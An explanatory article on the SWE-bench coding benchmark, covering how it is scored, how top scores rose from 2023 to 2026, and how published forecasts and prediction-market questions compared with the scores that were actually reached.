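# Forecasts of SWE-bench scores compared with realized progress

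## What SWE-bench measures and how its scores rose

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, and a system solves it only if its change to the project's code passes the project's own tests. The score, or solve rate, is the share of problems solved. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023) with 2,294 problems, of which the best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 96.0% on a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

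SWE-bench scores are public and dated, which makes them convenient to make predictions about. From 2023 on, researchers, bloggers and users of forecasting platforms published many predictions of future scores. Judging these predictions requires care about which score is meant, because one model can have several SWE-bench scores on the same day.

### One problem from start to finish

The problems come from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a fault in a project by opening an "issue", and programmers submit a fix as a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept the 2,294 pull requests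 for which at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user called the function kernS on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and got an error because the function read a variable, kern, before it had a value. The AI system under test receives this issue and a copy of the repository as it stood before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why kern has no value in this case, and edit the code without breaking anything else. Finding the right place is often a large part of the work, because an average repository in SWE-bench has about 3,000 non-test files containing 438,000 lines, while an average issue is 195 words long. The human repairs average only 33 lines across 1.7 files.

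The system submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The evaluator applies it to the repository and runs two groups of tests that the system has not seen. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the SymPy case, they check the example from the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that fix one thing but break another. The median problem has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A problem counts as solved if every test in both groups passes, even if the patch differs from the human one.

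SWE-bench gives no partial credit. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes some failures of Devin, the company's programming agent. One issue asked for a new option on all the dataset loaders in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin added it correctly to several loaders but missed two, and scored zero. It also scored zero on a problem about comparison operators in SymPy, where it edited the wrong class and changed one operator when four needed work. So a solve rate of 14% does not mean that the system made no progress on the other 86%, and a rising rate may partly reflect near misses becoming full solutions.

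### The full set, Verified and their relatives

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 problems. Some are nearly impossible, for instance because a hidden test checks for the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI removed it if any of them had a serious complaint about a vague issue or an unfair test. This removed 68.3% of the sample, which OpenAI itself thought was probably too many, and left about 540 problems. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many of the time-consuming ones as it could, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most later forecasts refer to this version.

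Although the selection favored long problems, Verified is mostly a test of short repairs. Reviewers estimated that a competent developer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 problems and more than an hour for only 45.

Scores on the full set and on Verified are not comparable. With the same scaffold (the software around the model), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Some of that increase came from an easier mix of problems. But OpenAI also found higher scores within individual difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the screening had removed broken problems as well as hard ones. A forecast for the full set is therefore of little use for predicting Verified scores unless someone converts it, and a single comparison using one model and one scaffold is weak evidence for how to do that.

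Other versions of SWE-bench include Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained problems that is cheaper to run; Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages; and Multimodal, which has problems whose issues include images. SWE-bench Pro uses harder problems that require larger changes across several files, drawn from projects under active maintenance. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on Pro in the same month that it scored 96.0% on Verified, so a headline that says only "SWE-bench" can mislead readers by nearly 17 points.

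### Scaffolds and attempts

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold gives it tools, prompts and chances to try again, so a SWE-bench score measures the two together. The 2023 tests used hardly any scaffold. A keyword search picked files that looked relevant to the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one attempt, without running anything. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code. Showing Claude 2 more of the repository lowered its solve rate from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) to 1.22% with 50,000. The rate reached 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave the model exactly the files that the human fix had changed.

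Cognition gave Devin the repository and up to 45 minutes to explore it, edit, run code and correct its own mistakes. On one scikit-learn problem, Devin followed the issue's instructions exactly, which broke the program, then ran the tests, saw the error and fixed it. It solved 13.86% of a random sample of problems, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Cognition did not hold the underlying model fixed, so this score does not isolate the scaffold's effect. OpenAI's review of the public SWE-bench Lite leaderboard offers a cleaner comparison between two entries listed as GPT-4, which solved 2.7% of the problems with an early retrieval scaffold and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR.

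Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through scaffolds, prompts and extra computation. Because differences in elicitation make models hard to compare, the SWE-bench team also runs a ranking called "Bash Only", in which every model works on the 500 Verified problems in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The model gets only a command line, where it issues a command, receives the output, and continues until it submits. The team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of this scaffold are not necessarily comparable. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in early 2026 that giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair but leaves out the quality of each developer's own tools.

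In the independent runs in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved fewer problems with those tools than with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a bare command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and 76.2% in a commercial tool from Factory. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The runs in Codex and Claude Code were much shorter, at around two minutes per problem against seven to nine and a half, so they may have scored lower simply because they used less computation.

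The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. Pass@1 is the solve rate when a system gets a single attempt at each problem. Pass@k is the solve rate when the best of k attempts counts, so that one success in k is enough. Suppose a system solves problem i with probability pᵢ on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. Then, in expectation:

- pass@1 is the average of pᵢ over all problems;
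- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 depends on how a system's failures are distributed across problems. If a system always solves the same 60% of problems and never the rest, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 60%. If it instead has a 60% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@1 is still 60%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Calculating either measure from the other requires the results for each problem.

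Two practices resemble pass@k but differ from it. Anthropic averages over five trials, which gives a less noisy pass@1 score. Some systems on the full Verified leaderboard generate several attempts and choose one to submit without access to the hidden tests. Their scores count as single submissions but can exceed the model's pass@1, up to the pass@k of the attempts they chose from.

### The scores

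The table lists dated scores that were at or near the best at the time, and separates the full SWE-bench set from SWE-bench Verified. It does not include every record.

| Date | System | Solve rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full SWE-bench (2,294 problems)** | | | |
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword retrieval | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Devin, on a random 570 problems | 13.86% | Cognition |
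| March 2024 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | Top leaderboard entry | 20% | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | Leading leaderboard entry | 29.38% | Public leaderboard |
| **SWE-bench Verified (500 problems)** | | | |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | 49% | Developer, at release |
| December 2024 | Leading leaderboard entry | about 62% | Public leaderboard |
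| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | Developer, at release |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Developer, at release |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Developer, in its system card |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic |

Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling alone, so it was not clearly ahead of SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold that scored 12.47% on the whole set. The December 2024 row covers systems on the public leaderboard and leaves out o3, which OpenAI previewed that month at 71.7% but had not yet released. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a collection of published results, also lists the November 2025 score and marks it as self-reported. The Mythos 5 score comes from R&D World (2026), which took it from Anthropic's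 system card. Mythos Preview's 93.9% is an average of five trials and comes from Anthropic's system card for that model.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly. It gained nearly 30 points between August and December 2024 and about 19 more over the next eleven months, then stayed flat for a while. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, slightly below its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, scored 80.6%. In April, Mythos Preview scored 13 points above all of them.

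Vals AI splits the problems by the reviewers' time estimates, which gives some idea of where the late gains fell. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, both run in mini-SWE-agent, the solve rate rose from 88% to 98% on problems of under fifteen minutes, from 75% to 97% on those of fifteen minutes to an hour, and from 40% to 90% on those of one to four hours. The rate rose most in the last of these groups, but it has only 42 problems. The group of fifteen minutes to an hour has 261, and it accounted for more than half of the additional problems solved.

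Small gaps between models' scores on SWE-bench Verified mean little. One problem is worth 0.2 points, and an 80% score has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the 500 problems are treated as a sample of a wider class of tasks. Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.6 by about a point in the ranking that Willison looked at, but Vals AI, using the same scaffold, had Opus 4.6 ahead by 1.8 points.

Developers' own figures also tend to be higher than independent ones for models from before the summer of 2026: 87.6% against 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 80.9% against 76.4% for Opus 4.5. For Opus 5, however, Vals AI's figure of 97.00% is higher than Anthropic's 96.0%. The Vals AI figure, from a September 2026 page, is the highest of all these scores and corresponds to 15 unsolved problems.

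Not every tester uses all 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on the institute's machines. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 before it moved to the full 500. Epoch AI calculates that its own omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a much smaller effect in practice. Its change of scaffold in February 2026 had a larger effect, and scores improved significantly when it re-ran key models. Anyone who read a trend off its chart across that date would have mistaken the effect of better test software for progress in the models.

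By 2026 fewer parties were publishing new scores. Anthropic still reports SWE-bench Verified, but the Opus 5 system card gives the score only in the body, while its summary table includes Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal. Google reported a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May. OpenAI has stopped running Verified on its models because of concerns about its flaws and memorised solutions, so Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos Preview has no score for GPT-5.4. Vals AI supplied many of the missing scores while it was still testing, and by September 2026 its results included ten models from six developers at 90% or above. It has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish between systems.

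### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question specifies a target and a date, such as the highest solve rate that any system will have reached on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. A forecaster answers with a probability distribution over the possible scores. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome about eight times in ten, so checking calibration takes many questions. When many people answer the same question on a prediction platform, the community median is the middle value of all their forecasts on a given day. Other questions ask for the date when a system will first reach a score such as 90%, or for the probability that a score will pass some threshold by a given date.

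A forecasting question is settled, or resolved, by rules its writer sets in advance. These specify which source to read, which version of the benchmark to use, whether a developer's own claim is enough, and whether several attempts may count. For example, a question on whether Claude Opus 4.7 would score above 85% on Verified resolves yes if the source is the developer's announcement (87.6%) and no if it is Vals AI (82.0%). A forecaster who was right about the model could still lose by misreading the rules. A careful writer also states what happens if the named source stops updating, since this has already happened with this benchmark.

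## The view that scores would near their ceiling in 2025

At the end of 2024, there were good reasons to think that SWE-bench Verified scores would approach their ceiling within about a year. The top score had climbed steeply since August, and OpenAI had just previewed o3 at 71.7%. Between November 2024 and April 2025, several well-informed people published forecasts for 2025 that ranged from 85% to 94%. All were too high, as the best single-attempt score of the year was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Most of these forecasters had reasons that still look sensible.

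### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his forecast in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled that the best score had been 3 or 4% at the beginning of the year, and said that Anthropic's newest model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 50%. "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%," he said, adding that it might take less time. About two hours later in the interview, he guessed that models would reach "at least 90%" in another ten months.

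Part of his case rested on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep improving as developers increase network size, data and training time together. He had watched this happen since he worked on speech recognition in 2014, and at every stage he had heard reasons why it would stop. Critics thought that models would learn syntax but not meaning, or sentences but not paragraphs, or that developers would run out of data. Each time, developers found a way around the obstacle or more scale removed it. He also expected spending on a leading model to keep growing, from roughly a billion dollars in 2024 to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than ten billion in 2026. He did not claim to know why scaling works. He said that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten, and that models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands.

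Amodei also expected programming to change faster than almost any other kind of work. The people who build AI are programmers, so they quickly notice what a model gets wrong and know how to fix it. Farming is far from their daily work and will take longer. Programming also lets a model, in his words, "close the loop" by writing code, running it, seeing what happens and trying again, both during training and in use. Biology and hardware offer no such quick check. SWE-bench problems suit this argument well, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

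Amodei did not expect the rise to continue in a straight line. He placed programming on an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens near the top, and he expected it to slow soon because "you can only get to 100%". One can check how much slowing his forecast allowed for. The usual S-shaped formula becomes a straight line if one plots the log-odds of the score, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. The calculation goes as follows:

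- A score of 3% has log-odds of about −3.5, and a score of 50% has log-odds of 0.
- The rise from 3% to 50% in ten months is therefore a gain of about 0.35 a month.
- Ten more months at that rate bring the log-odds to 3.5, which is a score of 97%.
- The curve passes 90%, where the log-odds are 2.2, after a little more than six months.

So his 90% in ten to twelve months was already cautious by comparison with the trend he cited.

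The trend was less reliable than it sounded because it mixed scores from two versions of the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified did not exist in January 2024, so the 3% must come from another version, probably the full set, while the 50% is a Verified score. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, a difference of about 0.96 in log-odds. Adding that difference to the January score raises it to about 7.5% and lowers the pace to 0.25 log-odds a month, which gives about 92.5% after ten more months. That is still slightly above the 90% threshold. The correction is rough, but it suggests that mixing the versions does not explain much of the miss.

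Scaffolds are probably a bigger weakness in the extrapolation. The two GPT-4 entries on SWE-bench Lite scored 2.7% and 28.3%, and in log-odds that gap is about three quarters of the whole rise that Amodei described. A good part of the progress in 2024 may therefore have come from giving models decent tools for the first time. Developers could not expect another gain of that size from tools, so the pace could hold in 2025 only if comparable gains came from something else.

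A year after the interview the best score was 80.9%, and the first score above 90% came in April 2026. It is hard to judge how badly this reflects on Amodei because he gave a single number without a range. He said "I don't know" more than once while giving it, and in the same answer he complained about Twitter users who repeat his numbers without the caveats. As the head of a company that trains these models, he had better information than outsiders about what was coming, but he also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

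### The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey

The survey that opened the same month provides much better evidence, because several hundred people answered one question under fixed rules and many of them gave ranges. Adam Binksmith, who directs AI Digest, a site of AI explainers and demonstrations, organised it with Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that people were then arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall, and that the organisers wanted predictions on record before the year began. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 distinct respondents after filtering.

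There were eleven questions, all optional. Five asked for the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models, one asked about the revenue of AI companies, and one asked how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

The respondents were far from a cross-section of experts. AI Digest recruited most of them through posts on X and its newsletter, and some probably found the survey through well-known AI researchers they followed, who had shared their own answers. In Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would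 lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety but unusual elsewhere, and they would lead one to expect high forecasts.

The organisers asked what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be by 31 December 2025. Respondents could see a description of the benchmark, a chart of how long its problems would take a developer, and the best score at the time. The organisers gave no human score and noted only that a typical professional would solve less than 100% of the problems.

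They accepted only pass@1 scores, reasoning that a programmer who repairs a real bug usually cannot see the hidden tests, and so cannot try five repairs and keep the one that passes. They classed o3's 71.7% as a best-of-five result and did not count it, so the official record in December 2024 was 62%, up from 55% at the start of the month. Respondents could still treat o3 as evidence about models released in 2025, and some clearly did.

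### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, so the overall medians mostly reflect people who had seen o3's results. Binksmith and colleagues found the later forecasts generally more bullish.

The effect is clearest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The new score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, that median turned out to be well below the final score, while the median among later respondents was somewhat above it.

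The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 62% to 71.7%, and part of it may have come from the extra attempts. In May 2025, more than four months after OpenAI's preview, the best score that met the survey's rules was 70%. Anyone who took 71.7% as the level already reached in December was therefore starting too high by those rules.

There was also an error in the other direction. The survey's reference figures were several weeks out of date for a while, and some respondents who gave lower forecasts reasoned from 55%, the score of a coding agent from Amazon, instead of o3's 71.7%. This must have pulled the median down, so respondents who knew the latest results were probably more optimistic, as a group, than the published median suggests.

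Not all high forecasts depended on o3. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" on benchmarks, overestimating progress on nearly all of them except FrontierMath, and had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She pointed out that this is the reverse of the usual complaint that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate practical use.

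### The result

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the organisers settled the question at 80.9%. The difference is about 35 of the 500 problems. The gap is proportionally larger for unsolved problems, which forecasters expected to be 12% of the total and which were 19%. A smaller group of ten forecasters from Harvard's AI safety student team had a higher median, 94.2%, in February 2025 on *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

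SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks where the median forecast was clearly too high. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). It was too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, which tests hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). Overestimating AI in general therefore does not explain these respondents' miss on SWE-bench.

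Epoch AI also reports that, of the 378 people who answered the SWE-bench question, 146 gave a usable 80% interval, and 87% of those intervals contained the true value. The respondents look slightly underconfident on this measure, even though their median was off by seven points. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because all 146 intervals concern the same event. If Anthropic had released a model that scored 95% in December, many of them might have missed together. Still, a score of about 81% was well within the range that most of these people considered possible.

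Optimists about AI progress were not much less accurate than other forecasters. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. Those with later timelines did slightly better across all the benchmarks, with a mean score of +0.059 compared with −0.014, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

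### Why respondents expected about 90%

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, but those who predicted fast progress on SWE-bench Verified gave fairly consistent reasons.

Some thought the benchmark suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 had appeared a few months earlier, and o3 was its successor. Developers train such models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes is one such task. This is close to Amodei's point about closing the loop. Reasoning also offered a way for scores to keep rising after the scaffold gains of 2024, since it was a new source of improvement that had only just begun to show.

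Others pointed to the effort that developers put into this benchmark. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a new model, and some people in the industry had the job of raising the score. A score that companies advertise will probably rise faster than the general ability it is meant to measure.

Respondents also reasoned from companies' incentives when they forecast Cybench scores. They thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, and their forecast was 20 points too low. On both benchmarks, the forecast erred in the direction this reasoning pushed it. Guesses about what companies want to publish seem to have been a poor guide to scores, even when the guess about the incentive was plausible.

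The remaining argument was that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. Respondents took the best score to be about 72%, and many forecast a score near 90%, which they regarded as roughly the practical ceiling.

On a standard S-curve, a score p rises at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. At 72% it still rises at about four fifths of its top speed, and at 88% at about two fifths. So respondents were right that 72% lies on the steep part, and Amodei was also right that a slowdown was due. How soon a benchmark nears its ceiling depends on whether the underlying pace holds, which cannot be predicted from the curve.

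The median forecaster expected progress in 2025 to slow to between a third and a half of its 2024 pace, but it slowed even more. To reach the forecast 88% in a year, the log-odds had to rise by about 0.09 a month from 71.7%, or by about 0.125 a month from the official record of 62%. In 2024 they rose by 0.25 a month, after the correction for versions.

### How much forecasters should learn from it

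Epoch AI's analysis described all of these arguments as broadly right and called it "slightly puzzling" that scores had not ended closer to 90%. It said that faulty problems had probably not kept scores down, and suggested that models might still be failing some problems for ordinary reasons or that the result might be due to chance. It concluded that forecasters as a whole should not revise their views much because they had overshot.

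This view has a fair amount of merit. The question was settled by the best score at the deadline, and that score jumps when developers release models, so a release a few weeks earlier or later can shift the answer by several points. The miss was modest compared with the ranges forecasters gave. The median forecast was right or too low on the other four benchmarks, so lowering every forecast because of SWE-bench Verified would have made the others worse. Scores passed 88% about three months after the deadline.

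Chance is not a very satisfying explanation, though, when so many forecasts missed on the same side. Amodei, the survey's median respondent and the Harvard group were all too high. But their forecasts were not really independent. They had all seen the same sudden rise in 2024, and the Harvard group and most of the survey's respondents had also seen the o3 preview. Lifland and Dean, who helped to run the survey, then co-wrote the next forecast that missed. If shared evidence misled all of these people, their errors are closer to one mistake than to four.

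Epoch AI's writer gives some support to this reading when discussing FrontierMath. In May 2025 the writer expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The best score was 40.7%. The writer later blamed the miss partly on overreacting to o3's release, and thought a slight overreaction had been common among the survey's respondents. If the same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified, forecasters do have something to learn, though only about how much weight to give a developer's preview of an unreleased model.

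Forecasters who did well overall still overestimated progress on some benchmarks. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished 10th of the 413 people on the leaderboard and 8th of the 275 who answered after o3. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress. The median forecast was also too high, so his must have been further off than most. His colleagues Thomas Larsen, who came 16th, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, did worst on RE-Bench, also because they expected too much progress. All three did well on Cybench, where AI improved faster than the median forecast. They seem to be good forecasters who lean towards expecting fast progress, which hurt their results most on the benchmarks where progress was slower.

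### AI 2027's 85% by the middle of the year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, made the forecast with the most aggressive timing. It is a detailed scenario of AI development over the following years, written by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, and Larsen, Lifland and Dean. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research itself, which leads to superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario therefore depends heavily on progress in coding, and the SWE-bench forecast was one of its first checkpoints. In a footnote to its mid-2025 chapter, *AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would work increasingly like Devin and score 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

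The 85% was part of a fast scenario, and the authors could include it without thinking it the most likely outcome. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team had tried to be as plausible as possible given the level of detail. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine, even if any particular detail is unlikely. When the team began writing, the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median. By publication it was faster than the authors' medians, as a team member pointed out in an online discussion that autumn.

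Still, the footnote uses the word "forecast", and the chapter made few other claims that anyone could check. The forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) notes that the chapter contains only two quantitative predictions, the SWE-bench score and a score of 65% on OSWorld. An online tracker had given the scenario a perfect record up to then, but according to the post it did so by counting statements that were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario came out.

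Whether they were wrong was disputed for a few months. In October 2025 another forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), argued that the prediction had very nearly come true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on 29 September, which the post counted as three points short and one month late. A commenter objected that this score came from running many attempts in parallel and letting an internal scoring model choose among them, and that it was unclear whether such a score should count. The commenter also disputed the starting score. Another reader remarked that a miss of a month or two is not small for a prediction made only about four months ahead. The post's author then conceded that SWE-bench Verified in particular was behind the scenario's schedule, but still thought the delay unimportant.

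The AI Futures Project judged its own scenario more strictly than this sympathetic reader had. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) took 72% as the starting point and Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%, from August 2025, as the best actual score in the period. The score had risen 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth, and the paper called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". It also noted the similarity to the survey, which had forecast 88% when the actual score was 81%.

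The AI Futures Project then used the result differently from how Epoch AI advised. It writes down a detailed trajectory, later measures how fast actual progress is following it, and stretches or shrinks the rest of the schedule to match. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. Over all its quantitative predictions for 2025, the group arrived at a multiplier of about 0.65. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower items, while OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario.

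The scenario has AI research speeding up dramatically over the course of 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the speedup would instead run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group reports these dates, then moves them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

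The multiplier is less exact than it looks because it depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group scored 15 predictions, 7 of them about computing power. Their mean is 0.75 and their median is 0.84. The group preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got values between 0.58 and 0.66. SWE-bench Verified is one item among many under either method, so its miss had a limited effect on the overall estimate. The group did not treat the miss as noise, however, and reports that its expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025.

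## What prediction platforms expected, 2023 to 2026

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey could not revise their forecasts after it closed on 20 January 2025, but people on prediction platforms can revise theirs until a question closes. Two of these platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, have hosted questions about SWE-bench. The oldest question dates from when the best system solved about 2% of the problems.

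Metaculus scores its forecasters on accuracy, and they stake no money. Manifold is a market that runs mainly on a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A share in an outcome pays Ṁ1 if the outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of Ṁ0.59 amounts to a 59% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy shares, which pushes the price up.

How much skill an accurate forecast shows depends heavily on when it was made. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so the current record sets a minimum for the final score, and each passing month leaves less time for a surprise. A forecast made a week before the deadline can be almost exactly right and show very little skill.

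### Early questions on the full benchmark

Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) collected forecasts of the best score before 2025. It opened on 24 March 2024, the month Cognition announced Devin's score of 13.86%. An unassisted system has to find the files to edit by itself, whereas an assisted system receives the files that the human fix changed. The last median forecast from the 25 participants was 30.9%, the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 29.4% to 34.8%, and the result was 29.38%.

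The forecast missed by only a point and a half, but this is weak evidence of skill. The leading entry had probably already reached the final score of 29.38% when people last updated their forecasts, so they only had to predict whether another entry would beat it before New Year. Their lower quartile was 29.44%, just above the final score, which means they put about a 75% chance on this happening, and it didn't. In that case, copying the leading score from the leaderboard would have given a more accurate forecast.

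One of several Manifold markets that list many thresholds, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, opened before Devin, when the record was 1.96%. On 11 April 2025, its 26 traders gave every threshold from 32% to 90% a probability between 93% and 97%, and gave the 95% threshold a probability of 89%. The title leaves open whether a score on SWE-bench Verified counts. If it does, Claude Opus 5 passed even the 95% threshold in July 2026. If only the full set counts, even 90% may be out of reach because some of its problems are faulty.

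A companion market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, opened when the assisted record was 4.80%. On 1 November 2025 its 21 traders gave a 92% chance to a score of at least 50% and a 77% chance to a score of at least 85%.

An earlier version, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, had a deadline of 31 December 2024. On 20 September 2024 it had 20 traders, and the prices were 90% for a score of 20%, 46% for a score of 40% and 16% for a score of 80%. Being given the right files had raised Claude 2's solve rate by about 0.9 in log-odds. As a rough estimate, adding the same gain to the best full-set score of August 2024, 20%, gives about 39%. Agents that search a repository for themselves would gain less from the help, but 46% for a score of 40% was defensible. A score of 80% within about three months was far out of reach,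 so 16% was much too high.

### The best score of 2025

Both platforms adopted the survey's question about the best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025, so several groups answered it at different times under similar rules.

Romeo Dean, one of the survey's organisers, moderated a copy of it on Metaculus, which drew very few people. In the winter of 2024–25, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had a median of 77.3% from four forecasters, after moving 12 points in a single week. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* had a median of 79.8% from five forecasters, with the middle half between 74.5% and 85.4%. The actual result, 80.9%, was close to both medians. On 24 June 2026, nearly six months after the deadline, Metaculus still listed no resolution and gave 81.8% as the latest estimate.

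The Harvard students answered the same question between 9 and 17 February 2025 and were far less accurate. Their median was 13 points too high, and even their lower quartile on Metaculus, 90.5%, was nearly ten points above the result.

Manifold ran a market on the same question, in which traders bet on bands of scores, and named AI Digest, the survey's publisher, as the judge. It also ran a twin of the market in sweepcash, a currency that winners could redeem for cash. Manifold closed the twin, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, on 12 February 2025 because it was ending its cash prizes, so the last prices show what traders expected early in the year. Fifteen traders had put 29% on a score of 85–90%, 29% on 90–100%, 24% on 75–85% and 19% on anything lower. Spreading the probability evenly within each band gives a median of about 86%, two points below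 the survey's.

By 29 October 2025, 51 people had traded in the play-money version on Manifold. They put the chance of a score of 75–85% at 59%, of 85–90% at 31% and of 90–100% at 5%, which implies a median score of about 83%.

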